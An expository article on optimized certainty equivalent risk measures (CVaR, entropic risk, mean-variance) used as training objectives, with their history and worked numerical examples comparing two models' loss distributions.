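# Optimized certainty equivalent risk measures as training objectives

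## Average loss, tail loss and certainty equivalents

An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a single number that summarises an uncertain quantity and accounts for how bad its bad outcomes are. The idea comes from the economics of decisions under uncertainty, and finance later adopted it to measure risk. In machine learning, a model can be trained to minimise the OCE of its errors instead of their average, which is what ordinary training minimises. Large errors count for more in the OCE than in the average, so training on an OCE puts more emphasis on the examples the model handles worst.

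### The loss distribution and its mean

Training starts with a loss function, which assigns a numerical penalty to a model's output on one example. The simplest for a classifier is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A model's loss distribution is the distribution of losses that a fixed model gets on randomly drawn examples. The mean of this distribution is the expected loss.

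Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, because nobody knows the distribution of future examples. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average over the n examples at hand,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h; z_i),$$

where h is the model, z_i the i-th training example and ℓ the loss function. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is an old name for expected loss: Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, find it in the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 treated statistical inference as a choice among decisions with different expected losses. Finance, confusingly, uses "risk measure" for any rule that turns an uncertain position into a number describing its downside, and writing on the OCE follows finance. Below, the mean is always "expected loss".

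Zero-one loss takes only two values, so its mean, the error rate, determines the whole distribution. Much of early learning theory dealt with this case, including the perceptron of the late 1950s and Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work of 1971. When a loss can take many values, very different distributions can have the same mean.

Two hypothetical models make predictions on the same 100 examples. Model A has a loss of 0.9 on fifty of them and 1.1 on the other fifty, for a mean of 1.0. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on ninety-five and 10 on the remaining five, for a mean of 0.975. ERM would select B because its mean loss is lower. That may well be the right choice if a loss of 10 is only a nuisance. If it represents a missed tumour, most people would want A, but they can't express that preference using the mean.

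### Reasons for looking past the average

Holland and Tanabe list several situations, including class imbalance, in which a model with the lowest possible average loss still performs badly in a way that matters. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that always answers "no tumour" is wrong on only 1% of scans, but its balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, is 50%.

Under-represented groups raise much the same problem. If a group makes up 5% of the data, doubling its average loss from 1 to 2 raises the overall mean by only 0.05. Holland and Tanabe point out that this can happen in datasets with no field for ethnicity, gender or economic status. The developer then cannot give the neglected group more weight, because the data do not show who belongs to it. An objective that responds to large losses needs no group labels, but it helps the neglected group only if the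 large losses fall on that group, which developers have to check case by case.

Distribution shift, where the examples met in use differ from those in training, also affects the two models differently. Model B's mean loss is 0.975 when its hard examples make up 5% of the total, but rises to 3.35 if they make up 30%. Model A's mean loss stays between 0.9 and 1.1 however the mix of those 100 examples changes.

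Rare, severe failures are the remaining concern, and the one closest to finance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) lists finance, risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, medical decision support and safe learning as areas where a small mean loss can hide such failures. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) notes that people making high-stakes decisions may be sensitive to losses of particular sizes. The mean cannot reflect this preference, because ten losses of 1 add as much to it as a single loss of 10.

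All of these aim to improve the tail, the part of the distribution with the largest losses, for its own sake. This motive is easily confused with another. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, observe that some researchers concentrate on high-loss examples because they expect this to speed up training or eventually improve the average. An experiment that reports only average accuracy provides evidence about the average but very little about the tail.

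### Quantiles and tail averages

The obvious way to describe the tail of a loss distribution is to say where it starts, for example at the 95% quantile. This is the smallest number with at least 95% of losses at or below it. In finance, it is called value at risk (VaR), and banks have long used it to decide how much capital to hold against a position.

The quantile has a serious fault, which is that it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. In the two models above, Model A's 95% quantile is 1.1. Model B's is 0.5, because exactly ninety-five of its losses are 0.5 and the other five lie beyond the cut. Raising those five losses from 10 to 1,000 would not change the quantile. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe considerable risks as "hidden" behind the threshold in this way.

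Value at risk can also penalise diversification. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. The value at risk of each loan alone, measured as the 95% quantile of its loss, is zero. The chance that at least one loan fails is 7.84%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. It is always at least as large as the quantile that marks the start of this tail, because every loss in the average is at least that large.

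| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| 95% quantile | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1.1 | 5.25 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.1 | 10 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean loss, and as α shrinks it approaches the largest loss. Here α is always the fraction of losses that goes into the average, but many papers use the opposite convention, so that "CVaR at 95%" means the average of the worst 5%. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk.

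### Utility and the certainty equivalent

CVaR is one member of the OCE family, which takes its name from much older ideas about gambles. For now, the numbers represent gains rather than losses, so larger ones are better.

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and receives 2^K ducats, where K is the number of tosses. A first-toss win pays 2 with probability 1/2, a second-toss win pays 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet it seems irrational to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the payout instead. K averages 2, so the average logarithm is 2 log 2, or log 4. Someone who values money by its logarithm would therefore be indifferent between playing the game and receiving 4 ducats for certain.

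The function applied to the payout (here the logarithm) is a utility function u. The game's certainty equivalent is four ducats, the sure amount that the person judges as good as the gamble. In symbols, it is the number c with u(c) = E[u(X)]. If u is concave (each further ducat adds less utility than the one before), the certainty equivalent cannot exceed the mean, and the difference is what the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty. In the twentieth century, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this approach a foundation by stating axioms about preferences under which a rational agent must rank gambles by expected utility.

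When the utility function u is strictly increasing, the certainty equivalent ranks policies in the same order as expected utility. *TAP* (2026), a paper on tail-aware post-training, proves this from the fact that the inverse of u is also strictly increasing. Unlike expected utility, the certainty equivalent is in the same units as the original quantity, so it can be compared directly with the mean.

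Adding a sure amount to every outcome of a gamble does not always raise its certainty equivalent by that amount. Under logarithmic utility, a coin flip that pays 1 or 4 ducats has a certainty equivalent of 2. Adding 10 ducats to both outcomes raises it to about 12.41, not 12. This is plausible as psychology, since a richer person may well mind a small gamble less, but it is a nuisance in a risk measure, because the measured risk changes even though the uncertainty is the same. Föllmer and Weber cite a 1931 result of Bruno de Finetti which implies that only exponential utility and its limiting case, linear utility, avoid this problem.

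### Taking part of the amount now

The optimised version avoids this problem by letting the person choose an amount λ of an uncertain income X to commit to today, counted at face value. The remainder, X − λ, is still uncertain, and the person values it at E[u(X − λ)]. The total is λ + E[u(X − λ)], and the OCE is the largest total that any λ can produce. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, interpret λ as the part of a future income that a decision maker consumes now. By convention, u(0) = 0 and u has slope 1 at zero, so a very small remainder is worth about its face value.

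Suppose income is equally likely to be 0, 40, 80 or 120, with a mean of 60. Each unit of income above the commitment counts for half a unit, and each unit of shortfall counts double. This u has a kink at zero, with slope 1/2 above and 2 below, which satisfies the convention because 1 lies between them. Committing to nothing gives a total of 30. Committing to 40 gives 35, to 80 gives 25, and to 120 gives 0. The best choice is therefore 40, and the OCE is 35.

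The ordinary certainty equivalent under the same utility function is 60, with no discount for uncertainty, because none of the four payments is below zero and so all of them lie on the same straight arm of u. Choosing λ moves the kink into the middle of the distribution, so that u has different slopes for good and bad outcomes. It also removes the problem with constants, because if every payment rises by 10, the person commits to 10 more and the OCE rises by exactly 10, whatever the shape of u.

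### From gains to losses

Training aims to make a loss L small, so we apply the utility version to the gain −L. To write the result directly in terms of losses, we define a disutility function φ(t) = −u(−t), where the inner minus sign turns the loss into a gain and the outer one turns utility into a penalty. If u is concave, φ is convex. The maximization becomes a minimization, and the OCE of a loss is the minimum over λ of λ + E[φ(L − λ)].

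If the four numbers in the example, 0, 40, 80 and 120, are losses, the disutility function doubles each unit of loss above the threshold λ and halves each unit below it. The best threshold is 80, which gives a total of 85. This is 25 above the mean, while the result for gains was 25 below it, so both are worse than the mean.

The original papers use both conventions. Lee and colleagues write in terms of losses. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, tends to keep the utility form. Xu and colleagues, for example, define CVaR as the average of the *lowest* outcomes, which is equivalent to the loss version with the sign reversed.

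### How the idea reached machine learning

Ben-Tal and Teboulle (1986), in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*, were not thinking about learning, or even mainly about finance. Their subject was optimisation under constraints that depend on random quantities. They replaced the random part of the problem with its certainty equivalent, which gave a deterministic problem with a penalty for violating the constraints on average. To work out the duality theory they introduced a "new certainty equivalent", or NCE, and this is the quantity that now carries the name OCE. (Holland and Tanabe find the later name peculiar, on the reasonable ground that one would expect it to refer to the best λ and not to the total.)

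In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". A position that does at least as well as another in every scenario should not count as riskier. Adding a sure amount of cash should lower the measured risk by that amount. Merging two positions should not create more risk than the sum of their separate risks, a condition that value at risk fails. Doubling a position should double its risk. This last property is the most doubtful, since it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size. Within a few years, several researchers had independently replaced it and the merging rule with a weaker requirement: the risk of a blend of two positions should be no greater than the same blend of their risks. This change gives the wider class of convex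 risk measures.

CVaR satisfies all four properties, but it is defined using a quantile, and quantiles are hard to optimise. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) avoided this problem by writing CVaR as the minimum, over a threshold, of a simple convex expression. An investor can then search over portfolios and thresholds at the same time, which also gives the value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev tried the method on a mix of large-company shares, small-company shares and US government bonds, and noted that it also applied outside finance.

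Their expression has the same form as the one Ben-Tal and Teboulle constructed fourteen years earlier. *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) made the connection explicit. Reversing the sign of the OCE for gains gives a family of convex risk measures, and one particular utility function gives CVaR.

Individual members of the family had appeared in machine learning for years. Takeda and Sugiyama, for example, showed that for one natural choice of loss, minimising CVaR amounts to training a known variant of the support vector machine, a standard classifier. But there was no common theory, and existing guarantees for CVaR were tied to particular algorithms or assumptions. Lee and colleagues supplied a common theory in 2020 by treating the OCE of the training losses as the quantity to minimise and studying how well the resulting model does on new data. They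 also defined an inverted OCE for the opposite approach, common when labels are unreliable, which concentrates on examples where the model's loss is already low.

*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) bounds the errors in estimating an OCE and its gradient from a finite sample. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) applies OCEs to reinforcement learning from previously collected data.

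## How the transform, the threshold and the average fit together

For a loss L and a disutility function φ, the OCE is

$$\mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L) = \inf_{\lambda}\,\bigl\{\lambda + \mathbb{E}[\phi(L-\lambda)]\bigr\}.$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value that the expression in braces reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, as λ varies. Usually some λ attains this value, which is then the minimum. The function φ must be convex and nondecreasing. As in the utility version, φ(0) = 0 and the slope at zero is 1 or, if φ has a kink there, 1 lies in the range from the left-hand slope to the right-hand slope.

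In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) interpret λ as cash paid in advance against an uncertain loss and φ as the cost of whatever remains. The advance payment is much like the income committed today in the utility version. If it exceeds the loss, the remainder is negative and lowers the total, but never by more than the amount overpaid.

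### The calculation for two models

From here on, the running example uses two new models, which are simpler than the earlier pair. Model A has a loss of 0.2 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 4.2 with probability 0.1, so its mean loss is 0.6 and its variance is 1.44. Model B has a loss of 0.7 on every example. ERM would select A.

Take φ(t) = t + 0.5t² and, to begin with, λ = 0.6. The calculation for Model A goes as follows.

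1. Subtract λ from each loss. The remainders are −0.4 and 3.6.
2. Apply φ. The results are −0.32 and 10.08.
3. Average them: 0.9 × (−0.32) + 0.1 × 10.08 = 0.72.
4. Add λ back, for a total of 1.32.
5. Repeat for other values of λ and keep the smallest total.

| λ | Remainders | After φ | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 and 4.2 | 0.22 and 13.02 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 4.0 | 0 and 12.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
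| 0.6 | −0.4 and 3.6 | −0.32 and 10.08 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | −0.8 and 3.2 | −0.48 and 8.32 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

For this φ, the total at any threshold λ is 1.32 + 0.5(λ − 0.6)². This is smallest at λ = 0.6, so the OCE of Model A is 1.32.

For model B, a threshold of 0.7 leaves a remainder of zero on every example, so the total is 0.7, and no other threshold gives a lower total. Training on this OCE would select B, although A has the lower mean loss.

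### The conditions on φ

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. The line through the origin with slope 1 is tangent to φ, so φ(t) ≥ t for every t. A sure loss of c therefore has an OCE of exactly c, because the total λ + φ(c − λ) is never less than λ + (c − λ) = c, and it equals c when λ = c.

If φ has no slope of 1 anywhere, the formula breaks down. With φ(t) = 2t, the total is 2E[L] − λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. If φ has a slope of 1 at a point other than zero, every OCE is off by the same constant, which doesn't change which model comes out best. *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Hamm, Salfeld and Weber, 2013) uses a quartic transform which, in terms of losses, equals (1 + t)⁴ − 1 when t is above −1 and stays at −1 below that. Its slope at zero is 4, and it gives a sure loss of c an OCE of about c − 0.47. Shifting the curve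 so that it passes through the origin with slope 1 corrects this.

A convex φ makes the formula penalize spread in the losses. Without convexity, the formula can reward spread, as Blier-Wong and colleagues show with a transform that is zero up to t = 0 and jumps to t + 1 beyond. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on half of its examples and another has a loss of 2 on a quarter, with zero loss otherwise. Both have a mean loss of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 for the first model and only 0.75 for the second, whose losses are more spread out. A curved concave φ is worse. Holland and Tanabe point out that the exponential transform becomes concave when its tilt is negative, and that the formula then gives minus infinity for every model.

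When φ is nondecreasing, a model whose loss is higher on every example can't get a lower OCE. The quadratic in the running example violates this condition, since t + 0.5t² rises again as t falls below −1. This doesn't affect Model A, whose smallest remainder at the best threshold is −0.4, but it can matter in other cases. Blier-Wong and colleagues take φ(t) = t + t² and a loss that is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The formula gives this loss a value of 6 and a sure loss of 4 a value of 4, even though the sure loss is never lower.

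Lee and colleagues' definition requires φ to be nondecreasing, but their examples include the full quadratic, which is not. The usual fix is to make φ constant to the left of its minimum, and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses the reward version of this truncated quadratic. With this change, the gamble between 0 and 4 gets 3.75, which is below 4 as it should be, and Model A's value stays at 1.32.

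### Finding the best threshold

For a fixed model, write the total as a function of the threshold alone:

$$G(\lambda) = \lambda + \mathbb{E}[\phi(L-\lambda)].$$

G is convex because φ is, so any point where its slope is zero is a minimum. Differentiating gives

$$G'(\lambda) = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\phi'(L-\lambda)],$$

and the best threshold λ* therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi'(L-\lambda^*)] = 1.$$

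In the advance-payment story, paying one more cent now reduces the later cost by the average slope of φ, in cents. If the average slope is above 1, it is worth paying more, and if it is below 1, the person has already paid too much. For Model A, φ'(t) = 1 + t, so at λ = 0.6 the slopes are 0.6 and 4.6, and their average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.

This derivation moves a derivative inside an average, which is not always valid. Hamm and colleagues note that it is valid when the losses are bounded and φ has a continuous derivative, because the slopes are then bounded too. In other cases, the step needs to be checked.

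A transform has no single slope at a kink, so the condition becomes that the average of the left-hand slopes is at most 1 and the average of the right-hand slopes is at least 1. In the earlier example, the losses were 0, 40, 80 and 120, and the slope was 1/2 below the threshold and 2 above it. At λ = 80, the loss of 80 is exactly at the kink. Counting its slope as 1/2 gives an average of 0.875, and counting it as 2 gives 1.25. Since 1 lies between these, 80 is a best threshold.

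*Robust optimized certainty equivalents and quantiles for loss positions with distribution uncertainty* (2023) derives the two-sided condition and also shows that the search for λ can be limited to the range of the losses. If λ is below the smallest loss, every remainder is positive and φ has slope at least 1 there, so raising λ reduces the average of φ by at least the increase in λ. If λ is above the largest loss, every remainder is negative and φ has slope at most 1 there, so lowering λ increases the average by at most the decrease in λ. The best threshold may not be unique. With φ(t) = t, the OCE is the expected loss, and every λ gives the same total.

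### The threshold as a shortfall risk

The condition on λ* links the OCE to another risk measure from finance. *Utility-based shortfall risk* is the smallest amount of capital t that brings the average of some penalty g down to an acceptable level a:

$$\mathrm{SR}_{g,a}(L) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[g(L-t)] \le a\}.$$

Setting g = φ' and a = 1 turns this into the threshold condition. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* proves that the resulting shortfall risk is a best threshold for the OCE if φ is increasing, is differentiable almost everywhere and has slopes both above and below 1. In the running example, the average of φ'(L − t) is 1.6 − t, which first drops to 1 at t = 0.6.

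The shortfall risk and the OCE generally differ. For Model A they are 0.6 and 1.32, because the OCE also includes 0.72, the average of the transform applied to the loss minus λ*. With the normalised exponential transform, this average is zero and the two are equal.

Because the average slope decreases as λ increases, λ* can be found by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the point where the slope crosses 1. For Model A, the interval can start as the range of the losses, 0.2 to 4.2. The average slope is below 1 at the midpoint, 2.2, so λ* must be lower. The slope is also below 1 at 1.2 and 0.7 but above 1 at 0.45, so after four steps λ* lies between 0.45 and 0.7.

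Hamm and colleagues addressed the harder case where the distribution is available only through random draws. They first estimated the threshold, λ*, by adjusting it after each draw, and then estimated the OCE by simulating the average at that threshold. They also considered solving for both together but judged it less efficient, since the equation for λ* doesn't contain the OCE. They tested the method on a standard normal distribution with an exponential transform, for which the exact threshold, with the sign changed to fit losses, is 1.347. Over 10,000 runs with one choice of step size, the average estimate of the threshold was 1.900 after 100 draws, 1.425 after 1,000 and 1.349 after 30,000.

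### Mean loss plus a penalty for spread

Lee and colleagues concede that the definition "may look mysterious at first glance", and they offer a form that is easier to read. Call the amount by which φ exceeds the straight line t the *excess disutility*, ψ(t) = φ(t) − t. Substituting t + ψ(t) for φ(t) in the definition gives

$$\lambda + \mathbb{E}[L-\lambda] + \mathbb{E}[\psi(L-\lambda)] = \mathbb{E}[L] + \mathbb{E}[\psi(L-\lambda)].$$

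The two λ terms outside ψ cancel, so

$$\mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L) = \mathbb{E}[L] + \inf_\lambda \mathbb{E}[\psi(L-\lambda)].$$

The OCE is therefore the mean loss plus a penalty for deviating from an anchor point, which is chosen to minimize the penalty. The function ψ is convex, zero at the origin and, because φ(t) ≥ t, never negative. The penalty is an average of values of ψ, so it can't be negative either, and the OCE is never below the mean loss.

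With ψ(t) = 0.5t², Model A's penalty is half the variance, or 0.72. The hard examples, with the rare loss of 4.2, contribute 0.648, or nine-tenths of the penalty. The easy examples, with the common loss of 0.2, contribute the other 0.072 because this ψ also penalizes losses below the anchor.

The shape of ψ near zero determines how much spread goes unpenalised. If ψ is positive everywhere except at zero and a best threshold exists, only a constant loss has an OCE equal to its mean. If instead φ(t) = t between −1 and 1 and φ curves upward only outside that range, losses that all lie within an interval of width 2 incur no penalty, so their OCE is their mean, which is the quantity ERM minimises.

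The OCE is also at most the largest possible loss. If λ equals that loss, every remainder is zero or negative. A nondecreasing φ with φ(0) = 0 is never positive there, so the total is at most λ. The OCE therefore lies between the mean loss and the largest loss. The full quadratic violated the upper bound when it gave 6 for a loss that never exceeds 4.

### Shifting, worsening and blending losses

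Lee and colleagues list three properties that make the OCE convenient to compute and optimise. Ben-Tal and Teboulle had already derived all three, and each has a short proof.

The OCE is shift-additive, meaning that adding a constant c to every loss adds c to the OCE. Substituting r = λ − c into the total λ + E[φ(L + c − λ)] gives c + r + E[φ(L − r)], and minimising over r gives c + OCE(L).

The OCE is monotone in the loss. If L₁ ≤ L₂ on every example, then OCE(L₁) ≤ OCE(L₂). Because φ is nondecreasing, φ(L₁ − λ) ≤ φ(L₂ − λ) for any λ. Averaging over the examples and adding λ preserve this inequality, so it also holds after minimizing over λ.

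*Convexity.* For any weight w between 0 and 1, the OCE of the blend wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ is at most w OCE(L₁) + (1 − w) OCE(L₂). Take any thresholds λ₁ and λ₂ for the two losses and use λ = wλ₁ + (1 − w)λ₂ for the blend. The convexity of φ gives

$$\phi\bigl(wL_1+(1-w)L_2-\lambda\bigr) \le w\,\phi(L_1-\lambda_1)+(1-w)\,\phi(L_2-\lambda_2).$$

Averaging both sides and adding λ shows that the blend's total is at most the weighted average of the two separate totals for every λ₁ and λ₂, including those that minimize the two totals.

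Convexity helps in training because every local minimum of a convex objective is a global minimum. If the loss on each example is convex in the model's parameters, as in linear regression with squared error, then the OCE is convex in them too. Holland and Tanabe stress that this requires φ to be nondecreasing as well as convex. A weighted average of two sets of parameters gives a loss on each example no higher than the same weighted average of their losses, so the proof needs monotonicity before it can use the inequality above. The total is also convex in the parameters and λ jointly, so a program can minimise over both at once. The losses of neural networks are far from convex in their weights, so for them the guarantee covers only the search over λ.

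Doubling every loss does not, in general, double the OCE. For Model A, it doubles the mean to 1.2 but quadruples the variance to 5.76, and the OCE rises from 1.32 to 4.08. A coefficient in φ that suits one loss function may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another with a different scale. Blier-Wong and colleagues recount Ben-Tal and Teboulle's result that, among finite, nondecreasing transforms with φ(t) > t everywhere except at zero, only piecewise linear ones make the OCE scale in proportion to the losses.

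### Pooling different kinds of examples

Pooling examples of different kinds into one dataset has the opposite effect on the OCE from blending, which adds two losses together on each example. Suppose a fraction w of the examples comes from one group and the rest from another. The OCE of the pooled losses is at least the weighted average of the two groups' OCEs, because the same λ must be used for both groups. For example, suppose all of Model A's easy examples belong to one group and all its hard ones to the other. The loss is constant within each group, so the groups' OCEs are 0.2 and 4.2, and their weighted average is 0.6. The pooled OCE is 1.32.

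This gap disappears if each group's losses can shift by a suitable constant, and Blier-Wong and colleagues use that fact to distinguish OCEs from all other risk measures. In their example, two financial institutions must take on two losses, X and Y, and toss a fair coin to decide who gets which. The coin toss adds to the risk each institution faces, but they can agree beforehand that whoever receives X pays an amount *a* to the other. Under an OCE, choosing *a* and λ together works like choosing a separate threshold for each outcome of the toss, and the right payment reduces the risk to the average of the risks of X and Y.

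They call this requirement Fair-Coin Compensation. They prove that OCEs are the only risk measures that satisfy it, value a sure loss at its own amount, and never give a lower value to a more spread-out loss with the same mean. The transform need not be monotone (the full quadratic is not), but adding monotonicity as a fourth axiom restricts the family to nondecreasing transforms. Value at risk fails the requirement, and so does the average of two CVaRs, one over the worst half of losses and the other over the worst quarter. Averaging two OCEs therefore does not generally produce another OCE.

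### Why not just average φ(loss)?

Fixing λ at zero gives a simpler objective, E[φ(L)], which also puts extra emphasis on large losses and doesn't require a search over λ. But the amount of emphasis then depends on where the zero of the loss scale is.

When φ(t) = t + 0.5t² is applied directly to the losses, its slope is 1.2 at a loss of 0.2 and 5.2 at a loss of 4.2. A small improvement on one of Model A's hard examples therefore counts 4.3 times as much as the same improvement on an easy one. If every loss rises by 10, the slopes become 11.2 and 15.2, and the ratio falls to 1.4. In the OCE, λ also rises by 10, so the remainders stay the same and the ratio is 7.7 both before and after the shift.

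The change can be large enough to reverse a decision:

| | Model A | Model B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of φ(L) | 1.50 | 0.945 | B |
| Average of φ(L + 10) | 67.50 | 67.945 | A |
| OCE of L | 1.32 | 0.70 | B |
| OCE of L + 10 | 11.32 | 10.70 | B |

Constants like this turn up in practice. The loss for a model that predicts a continuous quantity is often the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the true value. Measuring the quantity in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100, about 4.6, to every loss. This doesn't affect the quality of the predictions or which model ERM selects, but a developer who averages φ(loss) has unknowingly changed how much the hard examples count.

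Converting the average back into loss units, as the ordinary certainty equivalent does, doesn't help, because *TAP* shows that the gradients of the certainty equivalent and the average utility point in the same direction. The conversion also tends to lose convexity. According to *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), which works with gains, the ordinary certainty equivalent is concave only when the utility is linear or exponential. The exponential is the exception here too, because adding a constant to every loss multiplies all its slopes by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

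### When the construction breaks

Sometimes no λ attains the lowest total. This happens, for example, when φ(t) = max(t, 0), which satisfies all the conditions on φ, and the loss L follows a normal distribution. The total is then the average of the larger of L and λ, which always exceeds the mean loss but approaches it as λ goes to minus infinity. The OCE exists and equals the mean, but a program searching for the best threshold would never finish.

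This cannot happen if φ(t) is strictly greater than t for some positive t and for some negative t. The excess disutility ψ then rises at least linearly in both directions, so the total grows without limit as λ moves far up or down, and the minimum lies somewhere between. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* excludes "pathological cases" by assuming that the slope of G is negative or zero at one threshold and positive at another. For a finite set of losses, a best threshold always exists between the smallest and the largest.

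The more serious failure occurs when φ(L − λ) has no finite average. Bounded losses avoid this if φ is finite. For unbounded losses, *A Fourier Approach to the Computation of CV@R and Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2012) considers only random variables whose tails are light enough for the chosen φ. The OCE is then at least the mean loss and at most the average of φ(L), which is the total at λ = 0.

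Whether the OCE is finite depends on φ as much as on the tail of the losses. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is e^(−x), which gives a mean of 1. Under the exponential transform with tilt 0.5, the OCE is about 1.39. With tilt 1, the average is infinite for every λ, and so is the OCE. Any finite sample from this distribution still gives a finite number, so a developer would not notice the problem from the calculation.

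Even when the average is finite, the OCE can depend heavily on the far tail. Hamm and colleagues applied their quartic transform to a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Student t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, both with mean 0 and variance 5/3. The OCE was 1.65 for the normal distribution and 5.93 for the t-distribution, and the simulated estimate of the threshold could be quite inaccurate for the t-distribution. With four degrees of freedom, the t-distribution has no finite fourth moment, so the OCE is infinite.

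## Four standard transforms and what each does to the tail

Most machine-learning work on the OCE uses one of four transforms, which Lee and colleagues list together. The table gives each transform's closed form, best threshold, and values for the two models of the running example. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on nine examples in ten and 4.2 on the rest, and Model B has a loss of 0.7 on every example.

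| Objective | φ(t) | Closed form | Best λ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | t | mean of L | any | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | max(t, 0)/α | average of the worst fraction α | the (1 − α)-quantile | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | (exp(γt) − 1)/γ | (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] | the entropic risk itself | 2.05 | 0.7 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.5 | t + ct² | mean + c × variance | the mean | 1.32 | 0.7 |

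Model B scores 0.7 in every row because its loss never varies. Expected loss selects A, and the other three objectives select B at these settings. The first row follows from the definition, since λ + E[L − λ] = E[L] for every λ.

### Deriving the closed forms

For CVaR, the total to minimise is

$$G(\lambda) = \lambda + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L-\lambda,\,0)].$$

Raising λ slightly adds that amount to the first term. It also shrinks the excess on every example whose loss is above λ, which lowers the second term at a rate of P(L > λ)/α. So the total falls while more than a fraction α of the losses lie above λ, and rises once fewer than α do. The best λ is the (1 − α)-quantile, where the worst fraction α begins. If exactly a fraction α of the losses lie above it, the second term is their average excess over λ, and adding λ gives their average. Rockafellar and Uryasev minimised this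 expression over portfolios in 2000.

Model A shows why the formula is safer than the usual verbal definition. Only a tenth of its examples have the loss of 4.2, so its worst fifth consists of those and an equal number of easy ones, with an average loss of 2.2. The formula gives the same value, 0.2 + (0.1 × 4)/0.2 = 2.2. Many papers instead define CVaR as the mean of the losses beyond the quantile, which here is 0.2. The losses strictly above 0.2 average 4.2 and those at or above it average 0.6, so neither reading gives 2.2. Lee and colleagues use the first reading and note that it requires a continuous distribution. *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion* (Holland, 2022) uses the second. On a finite sample of n losses, the mismatch can be avoided if αn is a whole number k, because CVaR is then the average of the k largest losses, and the k-th largest is a best threshold.

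For entropic risk, the slope of φ at t is exp(γt). The average slope must equal 1 at the best threshold, so E[exp(γ(L − λ))] = 1. Taking the factor exp(−γλ) out of the average and solving gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}].$$

At this λ the average of φ is zero, so λ* is also the OCE. For Model A with γ = 1, the average of exp(L) is 0.9 × 1.22 + 0.1 × 66.69 = 7.77, and its logarithm is 2.05. The hard examples account for 86% of that average. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) studies the sample version of this quantity as a training objective and calls γ the tilt.

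For mean-variance, the total simplifies to E[L] + c E[(L − λ)²]. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the losses, so λ* = E[L] and the penalty is c times the variance.

### Where the preference moves from A to B

Each parameter starts at expected loss, where model A does better, and puts more weight on the tail as it moves away from that setting. The second row of the next table shows where the two models tie.

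| CVaR | Model A | Entropic risk | Model A | Mean-variance | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.60 | γ → 0 | 0.60 | c = 0 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.70 | γ = 0.122 | 0.70 | c = 0.069 | 0.70 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.00 | γ = 0.5 | 1.19 | c = 0.5 | 1.32 |
| α = 0.2 | 2.20 | γ = 1 | 2.05 | c = 1.25 | 2.40 |
| α = 0.1 | 4.20 | γ = 2 | 3.05 | c = 2.5 | 4.20 |
| α = 0.05 | 4.20 | γ = 10 | 3.97 | c = 3 | 4.92 |

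For α of at least 0.1, the CVaR of Model A is 0.2 + 0.4/α, which ties with Model B at 0.7 when α = 0.8. Any smaller α selects B. Under the entropic risk, the models tie when 0.9 + 0.1 exp(4γ) = exp(0.5γ), which gives γ ≈ 0.122, and any larger γ selects B. Under mean-variance, they tie at c = 0.1/1.44. None of these settings is extreme, because A's advantage on the mean is only 0.1 and its spread is large.

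Near the expected-loss end, entropic risk behaves like mean-variance. Expanding the logarithm for small γ gives

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}] \approx \mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(L).$$

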